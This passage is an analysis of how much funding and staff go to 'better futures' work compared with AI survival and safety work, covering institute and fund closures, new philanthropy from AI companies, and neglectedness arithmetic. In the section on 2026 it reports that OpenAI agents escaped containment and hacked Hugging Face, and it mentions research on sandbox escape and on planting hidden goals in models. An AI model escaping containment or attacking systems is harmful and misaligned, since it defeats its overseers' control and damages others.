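Neither institute seems to have offered much job security. FHI hired people on two- or three-year contracts and offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them. Sandberg defends this as the only way to take a chance on unusual candidates, since the university makes it almost impossible to fire anyone. Even GPI's second director, Vivalt, had her permanent position elsewhere. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, she explained that she was taking leave from the University of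 Toronto and would return in the autumn to teach. The closures therefore probably eliminated few permanent posts in the field.

FHI and GPI also had limited independence from donors. Until 2016, FHI got about 60% of its money from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. Open Philanthropy then became FHI's most important funder and also supported GPI. A nonprofit with the same donor would have been about as dependent on it.

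A university may still protect people who disagree with their funders. GPI paid researchers to study whether extinction risk deserved the priority that many longtermists gave it, and a charity that raises money to prevent extinction might find it awkward to do the same. But Sandberg writes that under Oxford's rules, FHI found it nearly impossible to hire senior people whose home discipline belonged to another faculty, and that the university's insistence on conventional credentials sometimes blocked candidates from under-represented groups.

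### Two funds that closed

The Long-Term Future Fund was a project of EA Funds, which pools donations from effective altruists. According to EA Funds, the fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and August 2026. It specialised in small, speculative projects, so it was a natural place for an individual philosopher or a new group to apply.

The Long-Term Future Fund closed because its managers wanted to stop running it and do other work that seemed more valuable, its outgoing lead explains in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Some of the most exciting grants, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, had also created legal and reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, with which EA Funds had merged. Another reason was that many more funders make AI safety grants now than in 2017.

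About three quarters of the remaining $3.7 million was for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. The rest was a seed grant for the replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, which will consider work on flourishing futures and digital sentience but expects to make few such grants.

Replacing a fund for the long-term future with a fund for AI may not mean less money for better futures, because the old fund had already spent several years giving mostly to AI risk and had shrunk. Manifund puts the old fund's giving at $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and expects the new fund to give about $4 million in 2026. If a tenth of that went to better futures, the resulting $400,000 may well be more than the old fund gave to such work in 2025.

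Longview Philanthropy closed its Emerging Challenges Fund, which raised money from more than 2,000 donors over four years and granted over $3.5 million, all to reduce risks from AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. According to Longview's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, the group closed it because a public fund takes a lot of attention and Longview is better at advising major donors. The closure doesn't reduce funding for better-futures work, and the sum is far too small to affect total funding for work on survival.

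The closures do leave small donors with fewer places to give. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, had relied on these two funds to allocate its Risks and Resilience Fund, which covers catastrophic risks. According to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, it approached eight possible replacements for evaluation in 2026, and only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready. Better futures were never part of the Risks and Resilience Fund's purpose.

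### ARIA's Collective Flourishing area

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds speculative research with British public money. Collective Flourishing was one of its "opportunity spaces", broad areas in which it may later set up funding programmes. Wheeler (2025) argued in *Collective Flourishing* that people risk drifting into futures they did not choose, because their tools for making decisions together haven't kept up with the complexity of the world. According to ARIA, one belief behind the area was that people need a way to turn conflicting values into shared plans.

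This is close to the topic labelled "AI for public reasoning" in the topic count, although Wheeler's interest in tools and protocols goes beyond AI. ARIA has its own test for neglectedness. Wheeler explains that an opportunity space should be under-explored relative to its potential impact.

In August 2026 ARIA merged Collective Flourishing, Mathematics for Safe AI and an existing area about trust under the third area's name, Trust Everything, Everywhere, as The Sociable reported. ARIA added a notice to Wheeler's paper saying that the remit continues in full and that the change affected no active funding. Obadia and Ammann (2026) also keep the old area's language in *Trust Everything, Everywhere*, where they call trust the bottleneck to collective flourishing.

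The merger doesn't change the 2026 totals, which include no money from Collective Flourishing, but it may matter later. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* lists two programmes open for funding, Safeguarded AI and Scaling Trust, and at least the first is AI safety research. New ideas about public deliberation will now compete with established programmes for the same directors' attention. Anyone who sorts public funding by area may also count all of the merged area's funding as AI safety.

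### The net effect on better-futures work

The changes among funders made almost no difference to better futures, but the loss of the two institutes did. FHI might have had seven people on better futures at its peak, and six of GPI's staff wrote about digital minds, which would make 13 in all. If both institutes still existed and nobody had moved elsewhere, the topic count for better futures would rise from 44–123 people to 57–136, and survival work would have about 24 more people from FHI. There would then be 8 to 27 people working on survival for each person working on better futures, compared with 9 to 34 now.

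Even this exaggerates the effect, because Butlin, Moorhouse and others already appear in the estimates for better-futures groups or in the allowances for independent researchers, and GPI's staff divided their time between several subjects. The real loss is probably fewer than ten full-time people, which is a lot for such a small field but explains very little of the gap with AI safety.

Both institutes had also closed by the time MacAskill and Trammell published their estimate. The estimate may already reflect the closures, so raising it again because of them would be a mistake.

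The loss of academic training could matter more than the loss of staff, because its effects will take years to appear. Survival work lost the same doctoral scholarships but still has many AI safety fellowships. Someone who wants to study the long-run future of digital minds can still apply to Eleos or look for a sympathetic supervisor at New York University, but they could once have found funding, colleagues and a degree together at Oxford.

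## Estimating whether the gap will last

The gap between survival work and better-futures work will probably last for several years, and perhaps much longer for subjects such as space governance. But the better-futures field is so small that a few dozen of the AI industry's newly rich employees could narrow the gap quickly.

### Why this year's budget is not enough

How neglected a problem is depends on the total people will spend on it while they can still solve it. Suppose two problems each get $10 million this year, and people have ten years to solve them. If funding for one stays flat, it gets $100 million over the decade. If funding for the other doubles every year, it gets about $10 billion, roughly 100 times as much, even though the two look equally neglected today.

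A donor gets less for their money on a problem whose funding is growing fast, because somebody else would probably have paid for the same project a year or two later. Funding that arrives after a lock-in doesn't count, because it comes too late to change the outcome.

Even rapid growth would take a long time to close a large gap. Suppose survival work gets $1.8 billion this year and grows by 20% a year, while better-futures work gets $30 million and grows by 50% a year. Survival work gets 60 times as much this year, and would still get 34 times as much in total over five years.

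MacAskill and Trammell's estimate is partly a forecast. They expect Flourishing to be more neglected "both now and in the near-term future" because they think people have a strong latent demand for survival.

### Latent demand

Latent demand is what people would pay for if they understood the danger. Forethought reasons that most people really don't want to die, so existential risk can be high only if somebody is making a serious mistake. For example, the people who control superintelligent AI would have to misjudge the danger or be willing to risk their lives for a bit more power. An accident bad enough to alarm people but not to end civilisation (a "warning shot") could turn some of this latent demand into money and political attention.

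MacAskill and Trammell estimate the size of this demand from the value of a statistical life, which the US government puts at around $10 million. This figure summarises what people will pay to reduce small risks. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying values a statistical life at $10 million. Now suppose a policy would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the United States by 0.1 percentage points. With about 340 million Americans, the sum is:

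340 million × $10 million × 0.001 = $3.4 trillion

MacAskill and Trammell say only that the total is over $1 trillion, and they don't expect anyone to spend that much. The calculation implies $10,000 per person, or $40,000 for a family of four, which many families don't have. People also have a reason to let others pay, since the policy would protect them whether or not they paid. But even a thousandth of $3.4 trillion would be $3.4 billion, almost twice what philanthropists will commit to survival work in 2026.

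There is no similar demand for the good use of resources beyond the solar system. If somebody allocates a distant galaxy badly, no voter alive today will lose anything, and the people who would lose don't exist yet. There is also no such demand for ensuring that a misaligned AI that kills us goes on to build something of value. MacAskill and Trammell expect such issues to stay extraordinarily neglected even if there were signs that they were pressing.

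But the argument doesn't cover all of Flourishing. In a footnote, MacAskill and Trammell concede that many people want to avoid authoritarian rule, whether it arises in the United States or results from an authoritarian country winning the race to AGI (AI that can do most work at least as well as people). They suggest that donors work on something else if such a subject turns out to be well funded. It is harder to predict whether AI welfare will stay neglected. People who grow attached to AI companions may demand protection for them, while anyone who profits from AI labour has a reason to oppose that protection.

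### What happened in 2026

OpenAI said during the year that a swarm of its agents had escaped containment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, an incident close to a warning shot. According to The Standard's *OpenAI and Poland NASK collaborate on AI safety research*, Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed other cases of rogue or undesired behaviour, and some industry figures called for regulation to slow AI development.

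Money for survival work roughly tripled in 2026, mostly because donors who already cared about AI safety decided to spend faster. The incidents can't have caused most of the increase, because the attack on Hugging Face happened in July. Coefficient Giving had been planning since the spring to allocate about $1 billion, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, which gave out more than twice what the fund had estimated, had closed to applicants in April.

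The funding that may have been a reaction to the incidents is much smaller. Besides the German GTR fund and Nvidia's gift of computing, Manifund lists a $5 million commitment by the company Mercor to safety research, including work on how AI systems escape from sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test them. It also lists a prize of $5 million to $20 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for AI companies that let each other inspect their security under independent supervision. Together, the four come to less than $100 million a year, and the incidents may not have prompted all of them.

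OpenAI made a far larger commitment in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company will offer tools, training and technical help to organisations that run critical services. Most of this shouldn't count as survival work, because a cyberattack on a water company could do great harm without threatening humanity's future. This weakens the argument from latent demand, because frightened people pay to prevent the kind of accident they have just seen, which may not be the kind that would end civilisation. Quality-adjusted spending on survival could therefore grow much more slowly than total spending on "AI safety".

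Interest in research on concentrated power seems to have risen a little. If the GTR fund splits its money evenly among its six priorities, concentrated power and AI's gradual effects on society will together get €2.4 million to €5.6 million a year. The upper figure is more than Forethought's whole budget. The new Transformative AI Fund also covers governance after AGI.

There are fewer signs of new interest in AI welfare. Manifund lists no new fund devoted to it, and the largest new offer to founders, Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, probably excludes it. Project Tailwind launched in September and offers $200,000 to more than $200 million to people who start AI safety organisations. It automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A group that works against AI-enabled coups might qualify, but a group that studies the legal rights of digital minds probably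 wouldn't. A single $200 million grant would be almost five times the upper estimate of what all better-futures work will receive in 2026, counted by topic.

### New money from AI companies

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of charitable money, all of which depend on the share price.

| Source | Approximate value | When the money could move |
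|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of the company's shares | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable yet |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | $76 billion at $95 a share | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The seven co-founders' pledges of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | Up to a year after the sale for many of their shares |

At $87.64 a share, the first two sources together are worth about $144 billion. The founders' pledges are the least certain, since Anthropic's filing calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Employees can also put their shares into donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity but don't have to pay any out each year, so working charities may wait years to receive it.

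Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, let alone better futures. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* describes charities preparing for donations to fight poverty and help wild animals. The gifts Anthropic has already announced are mostly for other causes. They include $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs and $50 million for nonprofits around San Francisco. Anthropic has also given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but this is political spending, not charity.

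The future size of the gap may depend on whether better-futures work gets 1% or 0.1% of the new money. Suppose donors spend the $144 billion evenly over 20 years, or $7.2 billion a year, and 10% goes to survival work. If 1% goes to better-futures work, survival work gains $720 million a year and better-futures work gains $72 million. On a topic count, survival work would then get 21 to 32 times as much money as better-futures work, compared with 40 to 150 times in 2026. If better-futures work gets only 0.1%, survival work would get 49 to 134 times as much.

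This would require very few people to take an interest. About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in the donation programme. If 1% of participants, or 26 people, had made average pledges, they would control about $750 million including the company's match. That could fund the whole better-futures field, at its largest estimated size, for more than 17 years. The pledges are surely very unequal, so one or two early employees might be enough.

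Funding for survival work could also grow substantially. KSL cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. If 5% of that went to survival work, the field's current budget would roughly double. Coefficient Giving's chief executive has also said that the organization may grow a lot, partly because it wants to spend faster in response to the new wealth.

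A huge new funder can direct most of its money outside both fields, as the OpenAI Foundation has. By late September, it had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes and paid out almost $200 million. It planned $130 million for AI resilience, one of its three priority programmes. That equals about a sixth of the commitments, and the programme also covers AI's impact on young people.

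The foundation has announced several large grants for other purposes. More than $125 million in grants will support scientific datasets. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) expect these datasets to help prevent and treat disease. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 local nonprofits that will share $50 million. Another $50 million will fund a partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to improve city services. These projects may do a lot of good, but none of them is mainly about the long-run future.

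### Survival first and the rest later

A donor could accept that the gap will last and still fund survival work first. If an AI takeover could happen within a decade, preventing it is more urgent than deciding who owns distant galaxies. One commenter on the Forethought newsletter argued for dealing with existential risk first if the next few years are unusually dangerous. If humanity survives, it could study everything else later, perhaps with help from AI systems that reason better than any philosopher. A stronger version of this argument is that better-futures research is pointless because a misaligned superintelligence would ignore it and an aligned one could do it for us.

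MacAskill agreed with the commenter, provided that less urgent work does stop being neglected later, but he thinks people generally overstate the case for leaving things until later. The argument from latent demand suggests that his condition may not hold. People who don't care about subtle moral mistakes today won't start caring just because they have survived a dangerous decade. A superintelligent AI could tell a government that millions of digital workers are suffering, but somebody has to ask, and legislators have to act on an answer that may cost voters a lot of money.

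The research itself might still happen. If AI makes a year of philosophical work almost free, a few curious people could commission more of it than the entire field produces today. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for research than for persuading people to act on the findings.

Some decisions also have to be made before superintelligence can help with them. MacAskill and Trammell point out that some challenges arise early, that some opportunities close early, and that early work can change how people use superintelligent help. For example, a general could seize power without a superintelligence if he had AI systems good enough to replace the soldiers who would refuse his orders. Those systems may exist before any AI could take over on its own. If his coup succeeded, he would decide which questions anyone could ask a later superintelligence.

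The two dangers may be only months apart, because an AI that can run an army may also be able to speed up AI research. That would make both dangers urgent, so it wouldn't be a reason to delay work on preventing coups.

Timing also matters for agreements to share power. Two rival countries might both promise today that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty, since neither knows which of them will win. The winner would have much less reason to make that promise afterwards.

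Space is a weaker example. MacAskill and Trammell expect rules on asteroid mining rights soon, and think these might become precedents for dividing much larger resources. But a future government with superintelligent advisers may ignore a mining treaty from the 2020s.

For subjects that can mostly wait, MacAskill and Trammell accept a major discount but argue that the expected value can still be very high after a 90% cut. In the illustration where Flourishing is a problem 36 times as large as Surviving, a 90% discount leaves it 3.6 times as large, while a 99% discount leaves it only about a third as large as Surviving. Their argument therefore depends heavily on the size of the discount, which nobody knows. The discount is also one of their reasons for rating Flourishing as less tractable, so applying it again alongside their tractability estimate would count it twice.

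### AI systems as researchers

AI systems may soon do much of the research in both fields, and a headcount would leave out their work. Technical AI safety seems likely to benefit first, because AI systems tend to improve fastest at tasks where a computer can score their attempts. For example, researchers can plant a hidden goal in a model and check whether a new method finds it. An automated researcher could try thousands of variations overnight and keep the ones that work. It couldn't test a theory of digital rights this way, because there is no known correct answer to check the theory against.

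This could widen the gap considerably. A count by topic gives survival work 9 to 34 times as many people as better-futures work today. If AI multiplied the output of survival researchers by ten and that of better-futures researchers by two, survival work would have the equivalent of 45 to 170 times as many.

That example probably exaggerates the effect. Almost half of the AI safety headcount works on governance, policy and advocacy, where success is also hard to score. A method that finds goals researchers planted may miss goals that a model developed on its own, so some of the extra output would be worth little. Some better-futures work has measurable targets too. Researchers can plant secret loyalties in a model and search for them, and score AI forecasting tools by whether their predictions come true.

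Timing may matter even more than measurability. MacAskill and Trammell note that some Flourishing issues, such as the governance of deep space, arise later in the intelligence explosion (a period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development), so more AI labour will go towards them. If somebody puts AI systems to work on space governance, it could receive more research in the few years before anyone leaves for another star than AI safety has received so far. It would then be very neglected in 2026 but not over the whole period that matters.

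### If superintelligence comes within three years

MacAskill and Trammell call lack of time one of the strongest objections to better-futures work. AI safety and AI governance took many years to develop as fields, and superintelligence might arrive before better-futures work can become one. Forethought concedes that work in its most neglected areas looks comparatively better if AGI is at least three years away.

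How much this matters depends on how likely you think a short timeline is. If you put the chance of superintelligence within three years at 40%, and assume that better-futures work started today would achieve nothing in that case, the work's expected value falls by 40%. The discount should be larger for a student who needs two years of training than for a donor who can fund an experienced researcher now.

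If the timeline is short, much of the new money would also arrive too late. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November of that year. If superintelligence arrived in 2029, a charity founded with their donations might have only a year or two to hire staff and produce results. The few dozen people who work on better futures today would then be a large share of everyone who worked on it before superintelligence arrived.

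This could make each of them more important, but they would also have fewer years to achieve anything. MacAskill and Mia Taylor took a cautious view of the question in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, January 2026).

With a longer timeline, more money may reach better-futures work than current budgets suggest. MacAskill and Trammell advise many people interested in the field to build up skills or savings now and contribute when there are more opportunities. No count for 2026 includes those savings. Someone who follows this advice and plans to fund research on digital rights in 2032 is betting that the question will still be open then.

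## Working out what an extra dollar or researcher achieves

Suppose two problems are equally large and equally tractable, and one gets $20 million a year while the other gets $1 billion. An extra dollar does about 50 times as much good when spent on the first problem. But better-futures work and survival work also differ in scale and tractability, and correcting for those differences could raise the 50-fold advantage into the thousands or eliminate it.

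### Three factors that multiply to good per dollar

80,000 Hours splits the good done by an extra dollar into scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra dollar)

The percentages cancel, which leaves good done per extra dollar. The split is useful because people can often guess each part even when they have no idea what an extra dollar achieves.

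Neglectedness is the only factor that doesn't require a guess about the future. If a field gets R dollars a year, one more dollar increases its funding by a fraction 1/R, so neglectedness is one divided by current resources. Likewise, one more researcher adds 2% to a field of 50 but about 0.09% to a field of 1,100.

80,000 Hours originally scored tractability by overall impression, but later redefined it as the share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. A doubling might remove 10% to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, and perhaps 1% where it is slow.

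80,000 Hours usually counts only the effort of people who intend to solve the problem, and accounts for everyone else's by lowering its estimate of tractability. For example, most progress against ageing probably comes from general biomedical research, so doubling the few institutes that study ageing directly would achieve less than you might expect. Similarly, courts, newspapers and election monitors do some of what a better-futures donor wants. You can leave their budgets out of the count, as long as you expect less from doubling the spending you do count.

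### Why a doubling might always be worth the same

The formula is most useful if tractability stays roughly constant as a field grows, so that going from 10 people to 20 solves about as much of the problem as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Cotton-Barratt gave a reason to expect this in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014).

Cotton-Barratt assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty of D dollars. The problem is solved once total spending reaches D, and spending less achieves nothing. Nobody knows D in advance, and for some problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor, nobody knows it even to the nearest power of ten. His rough test for such a problem is that no tenfold range has more than a 30% chance of containing D. He then treats every power of ten within the plausible range as equally likely.

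If the solution could plausibly cost anything from x to y, the chance of having it by the time total spending reaches z is:

ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Differentiating gives the chance that the next dollar brings success:

1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x))

The z in the denominator is the neglectedness factor. Strictly, z is the total ever spent on the problem, so an annual budget is only a stand-in.

Suppose two problems could each cost anything from $1 million to $100 billion to solve. That range covers five powers of ten, so each tenfold increase in spending has a 20% chance of success, and each doubling has about a 6% chance. The field working on the first problem has spent $20 million so far, and the field working on the second has spent $1 billion. Another $1 million has a 0.42% chance of solving the first problem and a 0.0087% chance of solving the second. The first chance is 49 times the second, slightly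 less than the 50-fold gap in past spending, because the extra million narrows that gap. A donor with $100 million would narrow it much more, and each of their dollars would on average add only 19 times as much chance of success in the smaller field.

If researchers would have recognised a solution and haven't found one, we also know that D is greater than what they have already spent. In the example, this raises the chance of success from the next million to 0.57% in the smaller field and 0.022% in the larger one. The ratio falls to 26 because the larger field has ruled out more of the range. So even when two problems look equally hard at the outset, dividing one budget by the other can overstate the smaller field's advantage by a factor of almost two.

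Better futures is made up of many problems. Cotton-Barratt covers this case in a companion post about areas, such as a research field or a campaign for several related laws, that contain many one-off problems. If the costs of these problems are spread over several powers of ten, and people solve the cheap ones first, each doubling of total spending solves roughly the same number of problems.

### Counting neglect twice

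In the formula, tractability means progress per percentage increase in resources. In conversation, people often use the word to mean progress per dollar, which already depends on the size of the field.

Someone comparing the $20 million field with the $1 billion field might notice that $1 million achieves about 50 times as much in the smaller one and record this as 50 times greater tractability. If they then multiply by the 50-fold difference in neglectedness, they get 2,500 instead of the correct 50.

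The mistake is harder to spot in a verbal argument. Forethought is optimistic partly because so few people pay attention to resources outside the solar system that someone could probably get sensible rules adopted with very little pushback. That may be true, but there is little pushback because few people are paying attention, which is already counted under neglectedness. You can check for this by imagining that both fields have the same number of people and asking which would make faster progress. Mining companies and defence ministries would presumably start to push back if 1,100 people worked on space governance.

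A similar mistake is possible with scale. When Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, raising Flourishing by one percentage point is worth 8 times as much as raising Surviving by one point. The more familiar ratio of 36 compares solving 1% of each problem, which means raising Flourishing by 0.9 points or Surviving by 0.2 points. MacAskill and Trammell prefer this second comparison, which fits the formula because tractability is also measured as a share of the problem. But if you estimate tractability by how hard it is to raise Flourishing by a point, the matching ratio is 8. At 99% and 1%, the two ratios are 99 and 9,801, so using the second with a per-point estimate of tractability would inflate the result by a factor of 99.

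### MacAskill and Trammell's figures multiplied out

MacAskill and Trammell estimate that Flourishing is about 100 times greater in scale than Surviving, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. Multiplied together, these estimates favour Flourishing by a factor of 10 (100 × 10 ÷ 100) to 1,000 (100 × 100 ÷ 10). The table repeats the calculation for other values of scale.

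| Surviving and Flourishing | Scale ratio | Least favourable to Flourishing | Neglect and tractability cancel | Most favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% and 50% | 1.9 | 0.19 | 1.9 | 19 |
| 80% and 10% | 36 | 3.6 | 36 | 360 |
| Their central view | 100 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 95% and 5% | 361 | 36 | 361 | 3,610 |
| 99% and 1% | 9,801 | 980 | 9,801 | 98,010 |

At 0.19, an extra dollar does about five times as much good in survival work as in better-futures work. You can reach that figure without extreme opinions, by assuming that humanity has a 35% chance of failing to Survive, that a surviving humanity would get halfway to the best feasible future, and that neglectedness and tractability are at the unfavourable ends of MacAskill and Trammell's own ranges.

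The product depends far more on scale than on neglectedness. Scale varies by a factor of about 5,000 between the top and bottom rows, while neglectedness and tractability together account for a factor of 100. Replacing the guess about neglectedness with the 2026 topic count of money, 40 to 150 times, would change the central range from 10 to 1,000 to 40 to 1,500. Raising your estimate of Flourishing from 8% to 50% would have a much larger effect.

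The extremes within each row may also be too far apart. They combine the least neglect with the worst tractability, or the most neglect with the best tractability, but more neglected subjects are probably also harder to make progress on. It's hard to get anyone to act on a subject nobody cares about, such as who should own distant galaxies. When neglect and difficulty rise together, their effects offset each other, and the product stays near the middle column.

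The central figures of 90% for Surviving and 8% for Flourishing give a scale ratio of about 100. If doubling a $1 billion survival field removed a tenth of the remaining risk, Surviving would rise to 91%. If Flourishing is 100 times less tractable, doubling a $20 million better-futures field would remove a thousandth of the shortfall and raise Flourishing to about 8.09%. Each change makes the future about 1% better in expectation, but the survival gain costs an extra $1 billion a year and the flourishing gain an extra $20 million.

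At Forethought's cost per person, $20 million would pay for about 60 people. The claim is then that 60 more people would make the entire long-run future 1% better in expectation, or 11% better if tractability is only 10 times lower. These are large effects to expect from 60 people, most of whom would be writing papers. Both percentages shrink in proportion if doubling survival work would remove less than a tenth of the risk, but the comparison between the fields stays the same.

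If you average the possible ratios to deal with the uncertainty, the result depends on which field is the numerator. Suppose a dollar spent on Flourishing is equally likely to do 0.2 or 1,000 times as much good as a dollar spent on survival. The average is about 500, which favours Flourishing. If you instead divide survival by Flourishing, the possible ratios are 5 and 0.001, and the average is about 2.5, which favours survival. To avoid this, you have to estimate the good done by a dollar in each field in the same fixed unit, average the estimates for each field separately, and then compare the two averages.

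All this makes it easier to understand the modest conclusion that the two fields are roughly comparable. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points mean a factor of ten. It is reasonably confident in differences of four points or more, and regards three or fewer as a close call. The central product of 100 equals four points, and the low end of 10 equals two. Some of 80,000 Hours' scores imply that one problem is 10,000 times more effective to work on than another, but it doesn't believe differences that large, because a very high score may just be a mistake and work on unpromising problems sometimes turns out to be unexpectedly useful.

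Another argument could raise the product. A world that needs saving from catastrophe is probably badly run, with worse prospects afterwards. Forethought imagines equal chances of a well-run world, with Flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, and a badly run one, with Flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. Average Flourishing is 10%. But if you learn that you have just prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that you are in the badly run world, and expected Flourishing falls to 1.9%. Preventing catastrophe is then worth about a fifth of what it would be worth if expected Flourishing were 10%.

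MacAskill and Trammell don't multiply their central figure by this factor, and they concede that the effect could be the opposite. If a given amount of computing power can support far more intelligence than we realise, an AI takeover is more likely, but preventing one also saves a more valuable future. They find this argument less convincing and call the question debatable. Applying the factor of five would raise the lowest product in the table from 0.19 to about 1.

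### When a small field is a bad sign

The assumption of diminishing returns is most likely to fail in a very small field. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius describes discovering issues that seemingly nobody was working on, such as baitfish, fish stocking and rodents fed to pet snakes. Starting on a new cause requires set-up work, including learning things that no earlier researcher has worked out, so this neglect was less of an advantage than it at first seemed.

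Feng argues that diminishing returns are common where the benefits are modular, additive and independent. Bed nets are an example, since each net protects the people under it whatever happens to the other nets. Returns may rise instead where one piece of work makes others more valuable, as seems to be the case for much better-futures work. For example, a philosopher's account of which AI systems can suffer is worth much more once lawyers can turn it into a draft law and officials will read the draft.

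80,000 Hours replies that diminishing returns are the norm. It says returns might rise at very small scales, but is unsure, because the first work on a problem also shows whether the problem is worth pursuing. It thinks rising returns are more common inside an organisation than across a whole problem. This view seems right for better futures in general, which has at least 44 people when counted by topic. It is less reassuring for space governance, where the next person hired may have almost no colleagues. In such a field, a donor may do better to fund a whole team or nothing, because a small grant would go mostly on set-up costs.

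Other problems need a minimum effort before anything happens. Cotton-Barratt's model already includes a threshold, and returns are smooth only because nobody knows where it is. He acknowledges that the pattern breaks when the minimum is known. If a task includes a routine part that will certainly cost $1 billion, raising spending from $10 million to $20 million can't finish it. A treaty on the rights of digital minds might be an example, since dozens of governments would have to negotiate for years, however good the philosophers' ideas were. Early money could still be valuable if it attracted other donors.

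A field may also be small because informed people looked at it and gave up. If all donors had the same values and information, they would keep moving money to wherever the next dollar did the most good, until it did equally well in every field they funded. You then couldn't use a field's size to decide where to give next, and a field with no funding would probably be a poor choice.

Real donors have different values, which 80,000 Hours considers one particularly important way for a problem to be neglected for bad reasons. If you care about something ten times as much as the average person, you should expect working on it to have about ten times as much impact by your own standards. 80,000 Hours thinks society greatly undervalues future generations, which would explain why governments neglect the very long run even if there is plenty they could do about it.

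But this explanation works much less well for longtermists. They value the very long run, and many have read the arguments for better-futures work, so their reluctance to fund it is some evidence that the opportunities are poor. Funders also say no for other reasons, so the evidence isn't strong. Good Ventures, for instance, turned down Forethought because the group didn't fit its preferences. Still, neglect by society at large should count for more in favour of better-futures work than neglect by longtermists.

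*Neglectedness is overrated* argues more broadly that effective altruists often dismiss popular causes as if extra effort there were wasted. The logarithmic model doesn't imply this. Another $1 million still achieves something in a $1 billion field, and if the problem is large and tractable enough, it may achieve more than it would in a $20 million field. This could be true of AI safety whenever a government is about to legislate, because a good draft of the law at that moment might achieve more than years of research on a subject ministers haven't heard of.

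### What makes Flourishing hard to improve

According to MacAskill and Trammell, if the case for work on Flourishing fails, it probably fails on tractability. One difficulty, which follows from their own explanation of the neglect, is that making people care about distant galaxies may be much harder than convincing them that a danger to their lives is real. There could also be active opposition. For example, people who benefit from AI labour might oppose welfare rights for AI systems.

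It is also easier to act alone on extinction risk than on better futures. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment, build bunkers or pay to develop far-UVC lights, which sterilise the air in a room. A company can put more money into alignment research. But the obvious steps on AI rights, space governance and collective decision-making require regulation, often in several countries at once.

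This contrast is only partial. An AI company can change the values it gives its models without waiting for a law, and close to half of the people in the AI safety headcount work on governance, policy and advocacy, where they too have to persuade governments.

Early work on some subjects may also turn out to be irrelevant, or may not produce useful results before superintelligence arrives.

On the optimistic side, Forethought argues that tractability varies less than scale or neglectedness. Suppose that doubling the resources spent on a typical problem solves 10% of it. If another problem is ten times less tractable, each doubling solves only 1%, so solving 10% would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, and few problems are that hard. If a problem is ten times more tractable than the typical one, a single doubling solves nearly all of it, so large, neglected problems of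 that kind must be rare. Most problems that seem at all tractable are therefore within a factor of about 100 of each other in tractability. The exceptions are problems that are impossible to solve in theory, such as perpetual motion, or that nobody has any plan for tackling, such as time travel.

If survival work is a typical problem in this sense, better-futures work could be ten times less tractable and still be within the normal range, but a factor of 100 would put it outside. The argument therefore seems to support the milder end of MacAskill and Trammell's estimate.

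However, the argument assumes that enough money could eventually solve the whole problem. Flourishing covers everything that might make the future fall short of the best, including choices that people will make thousands of years from now. If nothing anyone does today can affect nine tenths of the shortfall, no number of doublings of resources can solve more than one tenth of it, so either scale or tractability has to fall by a factor of ten. A broad definition makes this easy to miss, because adding a hopeless sub-problem raises the apparent scale without making the total look much less tractable. AI safety faces a similar limit, since no amount of technical research would remove all the risk of a takeover, but Flourishing is defined much more broadly.

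Forethought also points out that when hardly anyone has worked on a problem, nobody can be confident that it is intractable, so it's worth spending at least enough to find out. Since Flourishing includes many different subjects, it would be surprising if all of them were intractable. Both arguments are good reasons to fund exploration, but weaker reasons to give better-futures work as much priority as survival work. The first few million dollars of research should produce some evidence either way, and after that ignorance no longer counts in the field's favour.

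### The comparison with early AI safety

MacAskill and Trammell find the history of AI safety, and the benefits of building up a field early, more persuasive than any of their other arguments. They recall that not long ago, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were almost the only places to work on AI takeover or donate to. They were very sceptical that such work was tractable, and say they have been proved wrong. Research showed which approaches were promising, advances in machine learning made it clearer what might work, and new organisations gave researchers places to work and donors more to fund. There are now dozens of organisations, and MacAskill and Trammell expect that better-futures work could develop in the same way.

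This is useful evidence, especially because it comes from people who used to hold the sceptical view. But they mostly describe the growth of a field. Dozens of organisations can now use a donor's money, which was not true before, but tractability in the formula means the share of the problem that more money would solve. A field can absorb a lot of money without reducing the danger much. MacAskill and Trammell themselves suggest that field-building is arguably still the main way current AI safety work has an impact, so the final benefit lies mostly in the future there too.

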